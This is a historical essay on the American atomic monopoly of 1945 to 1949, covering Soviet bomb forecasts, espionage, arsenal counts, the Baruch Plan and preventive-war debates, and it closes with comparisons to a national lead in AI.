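The United States did not start with a large lead in physics. British scientists reported in July 1941 that a bomb was possible, and President Roosevelt learned of this in October and approved further work. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a Soviet agent's copy of the British report reached Moscow the same month. Soviet leaders did not act on it, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

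Roosevelt's decision came 46 months before Stalin's crash programme, and the American test came 49 months before the Soviet one. The United States therefore led mostly because it had committed earlier. After Stalin's decision, the Soviet Union took about as long as the Americans had, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million of its people and ruined much of its industry. By 1951 the Soviet programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

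The Soviet Union's main obstacle was uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Its scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which they estimated saved them a year on their first reactor. In 1946 they discovered large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Groves's control slowed them down, but it could not last, since uranium had seemed rare mainly because few people had looked for it.

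### Why the forecasts were wrong

The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts made by intelligence analysts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 | 2 |
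| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | 2 |
| US intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | 3 or more |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | 4 |

The people with the most secret information made some of the worst forecasts. Groves knew about the uranium and understood better than anyone how much industry a bomb required, and American industrialists had told him that Soviet industry was hopeless. One DuPont official said the Russians would not "live long enough to build one of these things", even with the plans (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). In 1948 Groves told the public that the Russians would need at least ten years to build a bomb, even with complete blueprints.

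Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles but overlooked Stalin's ability to put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's needs and to take factories from Eastern Europe. The physicists' estimates were closer because they gave more weight to the science, which was the easier part, so their accuracy may have been partly luck.

The CIA had better evidence about the Soviet nuclear programme than it used. In early 1947, an informant at a chemical works in eastern Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year, and calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead and decided that the Soviet Union could not have that much ore.

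Five days before the Soviet test, they again gave mid-1953 as the forecast date. According to the National Security Archive, they gave the same date three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced that it had happened.

Gordin adds that forecasters seldom said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable arsenal, so someone could say "five years" in 1945 and again in 1947 without seeming to have been wrong. Yet this was easier than forecasting when a rival will catch up in AI, because the Americans had one rival and knew exactly what it was trying to build.

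### What the spies gave away

The United States tried to keep its methods, its uranium purchases and the number of its bombs secret, and it protected the number much better than the methods. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked on uranium enrichment in New York and then on the bomb at Los Alamos, and passed what he learned about both to the Soviet Union. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, handed over samples of enriched uranium.

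The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that these men and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Fuchs alone with one to two years, according to the 1950 news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov gave almost the same figure, one or two years at most, in an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Their agreement is reassuring because Flerov had reason to play down the spies' help and the American officials had reason to stress it.

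These estimates are still judgments, and they may be too high. The committee thought the Soviet Union could avoid the costly false leads that the Americans had followed, but Holloway says the Soviets pursued every route to a bomb, as the Americans had. Having the design early would also have saved the Soviet scientists less time if they were waiting for uranium anyway.

Without the spies, a delay of one to two years would have put the Soviet test between August 1950 and August 1951, and Szilard, Bethe and Seitz would have been about right. None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage, which was still secret.

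Secrecy also kept Americans from judging their own strength. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control. McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

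### How many bombs there were

For most of its monopoly, the United States had closer to five or fifty atomic weapons than five hundred. The Department of Energy released official figures in 1993. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, published by NRDC, an American environmental organisation, gives higher figures.

| Year | Official count | NRDC's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
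| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

By both counts, the arsenal was small and grew quickly only at the end. The number of bombs ready to use was lower than even the official figures. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. Each bomb weighed around five tons, and a team of about 40 needed two days to put one together. Until 1949 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, and those bombers needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet cities and return.

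In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. By the official count, the United States did not have 123 until 1949 or 466 until 1952. The breakout time, even for the smaller number, was therefore about as long as the monopoly.

A committee of officers tried to work out what an attack would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined TROJAN, a plan for responding to Soviet aggression by bombing 70 urban areas in about 30 days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target. Even then, they expected that:

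- Soviet industry would lose 30% to 40% of its capacity, though not permanently;
- up to 2.7 million people would die, and another 4 million would be casualties;
- the Soviet government would not surrender or lose control, and most people would become more willing to fight;
- the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel would weaken it later.

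The highest estimate of deaths was about a tenth of the number the Soviet Union had just suffered in the Second World War without surrendering. The officers did not think the bomb could win a war by itself, but they still thought it would be invaluable once a war had begun, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

The second premise, that the lead was decisive, therefore looks false for most of the monopoly. The United States could do terrible harm to the Soviet Union, but it could not conquer it, reliably coerce it, or stop it from building a bomb. When Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948, the Americans responded by flying in food and coal. If the United States ever had an advantage large enough to win, it was probably around 1949 or 1950, when its arsenal was growing fast and the Soviet Union had few or no bombs. The spies may therefore have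 deprived the United States of the strongest year or two of its monopoly.

### The attempt to make control permanent

The main thing the United States tried to make permanent was international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who soon became the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, submitted a report written largely by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The report proposed an international authority that would own and control every dangerous step, from mining uranium to enriching it (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

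Ownership by the authority would have made cheating easier to recognise. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many such proposals started from the fact that nuclear energy has both peaceful and military uses. Because the same plants could serve either use, inspectors might struggle to tell which one a government intended. If only the authority could run these plants, any national plant would be a violation.

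Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He had added automatic punishment for violators to the proposal, and he insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would destroy its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could make any.

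Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded by proposing that disarmament come first. His plan, which Smith (1946) reported in a telegram to Washington, would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and destroyed the existing ones. The United States would have had to give up its bombs without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building their own. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its mines while the United States still had bombs.

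They also disagreed about the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American principles at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). With only one ally among the other eleven members, the Soviet Union had good reason to expect to lose any vote on punishment. But Baruch's rule would also have been hard to enforce, because punishing a great power could have meant war, and no voting rule could have made the other countries fight.

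A third problem was that the plan would have made a temporary American lead in experience permanent. If the agreement collapsed, American engineers could start making bombs again because they already knew how, while Soviet engineers would have stopped before learning.

Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had already ordered work on a Soviet bomb. The plan had failed by early 1947, though delegates continued to debate it into 1948. The United States had proposed equal treatment only after it was ahead, and it could not make the Soviet Union accept.

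### Who wanted to use the monopoly

From the beginning, some officials wanted to exploit the lead. A US Department of Energy history, published by its information office, OSTI, describes how Truman's advisers were divided in 1945. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to build bombs as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union more manageable. The scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant preferred to exchange information freely within an international organisation.

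Gentile, a military historian, found that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American planners, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans were so attached to the ideal of never striking first. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson talked openly of destroying Soviet "atomic nests", and the air force suspended him.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell is probably the most famous person accused of advocating preventive war. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 when Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. Blitz replies in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell proposed a conditional threat, meant to prevent war.

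They disagree mainly about what to call Russell's position. In a later reply, Perkins described it as the view that the West should fight unless the Soviet Union gave in to the threat and accepted international control. This was an ultimatum, so it is misleading to say that Russell simply wanted to bomb Russia, or to leave out that he was prepared to accept war if Stalin refused.

Russell later gave conflicting accounts. For a time he denied having held such a view, but in a 1959 BBC interview quoted in The Spectator (1996), he said the charge was "entirely true" and that he did not repent. Hayhurst also quotes him calling it "the worst thing" he ever said.

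The evidence about the mathematician John von Neumann is weaker. He was a vehement anti-Communist, and writers often quote him as saying that if someone proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. But *Life* magazine published the remark in 1957, after his death, and dated it to 1950. The remark is reasonable evidence of his opinions after the monopoly had ended, but not much evidence of what he urged while it lasted.

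### Why the United States held back

Several of Bostrom's reasons for restraint fit the case, but some are better supported than others. A shortage of bombs explains much of the restraint until 1948, when the United States had fewer bombs, by the official count, than TROJAN had targets. It explains less about 1949, when the arsenal more than tripled over the year, partly before the Soviet test and partly after it.

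Soviet land power is the best-supported explanation for the whole period. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, and Harmon and colleagues concluded in secret that bombing would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Time's *Background For War* made the same case to the public in 1950, arguing that Western Europe would be worth more to the Soviets than everything the Americans could destroy in the Soviet Union. By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, probably between 10 and 60 by the magazine's estimate.

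Moral objections also mattered, though American officers found it much harder to justify starting a war than killing civilians in one. The United States had already destroyed two cities, and its officers were planning for millions of deaths if the Soviet Union attacked first. Domestic politics also discouraged an attack, because a country that had just demobilised would have had to support another world war. NSC 68, a secret policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

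The forecasts gave leaders another reason to wait. A president who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 would have seen little need to decide in 1948. If the CIA had correctly predicted the Soviet test of August 1949, advocates of an ultimatum would have had a stronger argument.

These explanations are hard to separate because they all favoured the same choice. American leaders never had to decide whether to use a weapon that could disarm the Soviet Union quickly, with few deaths and no land war. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if AI gave it such a weapon.

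### What lasted after 1949

The monopoly and the uranium embargo both depended on the American lead. Once the Soviet Union had its own mines, reactors and designs, American secrecy could no longer keep it from having the bomb. The United States had far more warheads for years, but that advantage became steadily less useful as Soviet forces grew. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* records that the American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. By then the Soviet Union could destroy the United States in retaliation.

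Congress put American bombs under civilian control in 1946, and that arrangement outlasted the monopoly because it did not depend on Soviet weakness. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki, although nobody can say how much of this is due to American restraint during those four years and how much to later fear of retaliation.

International control came back in a weaker form. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allows only the five countries that had tested bombs before 1967 to keep them. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of that treaty together, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The right to keep the bomb was the most durable privilege of the early atomic age, and it went to all five countries, including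 the Soviet Union, which the Baruch Plan would have kept from getting one. This privilege outlasted the American lead because the countries strong enough to overturn it preferred to keep it.

### How AI differs from the bomb

A bomb does not help anyone design or build the next one. The Americans raised production from 4 bombs in 1947 to 123 in 1949 because people had improved the designs and produced more plutonium and enriched uranium. AI may help build its successors, so the atomic case is a poor guide to how large an AI lead could become.

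Every bomb design also needs scarce material, and the nearest equivalent in AI is chips. A country can search its own territory for uranium, as the Soviet Union did, but to make advanced chips it has to build an industry. Control of chips might therefore last longer, unless better algorithms made large numbers of them unnecessary.

The third difference is that an AI model can be copied, which could help either side. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but, as Flerov said, Soviet scientists and workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. A stolen AI model would need only chips to run on, so a lead in AI could end much more suddenly. The leader could copy its own model just as easily. In 1947 the United States had a monopoly but only 13 bombs, and it needed two more years to make enough for a large attack. A project with a decisive hacking system would not have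 to wait if it had enough chips to run thousands of copies at once.
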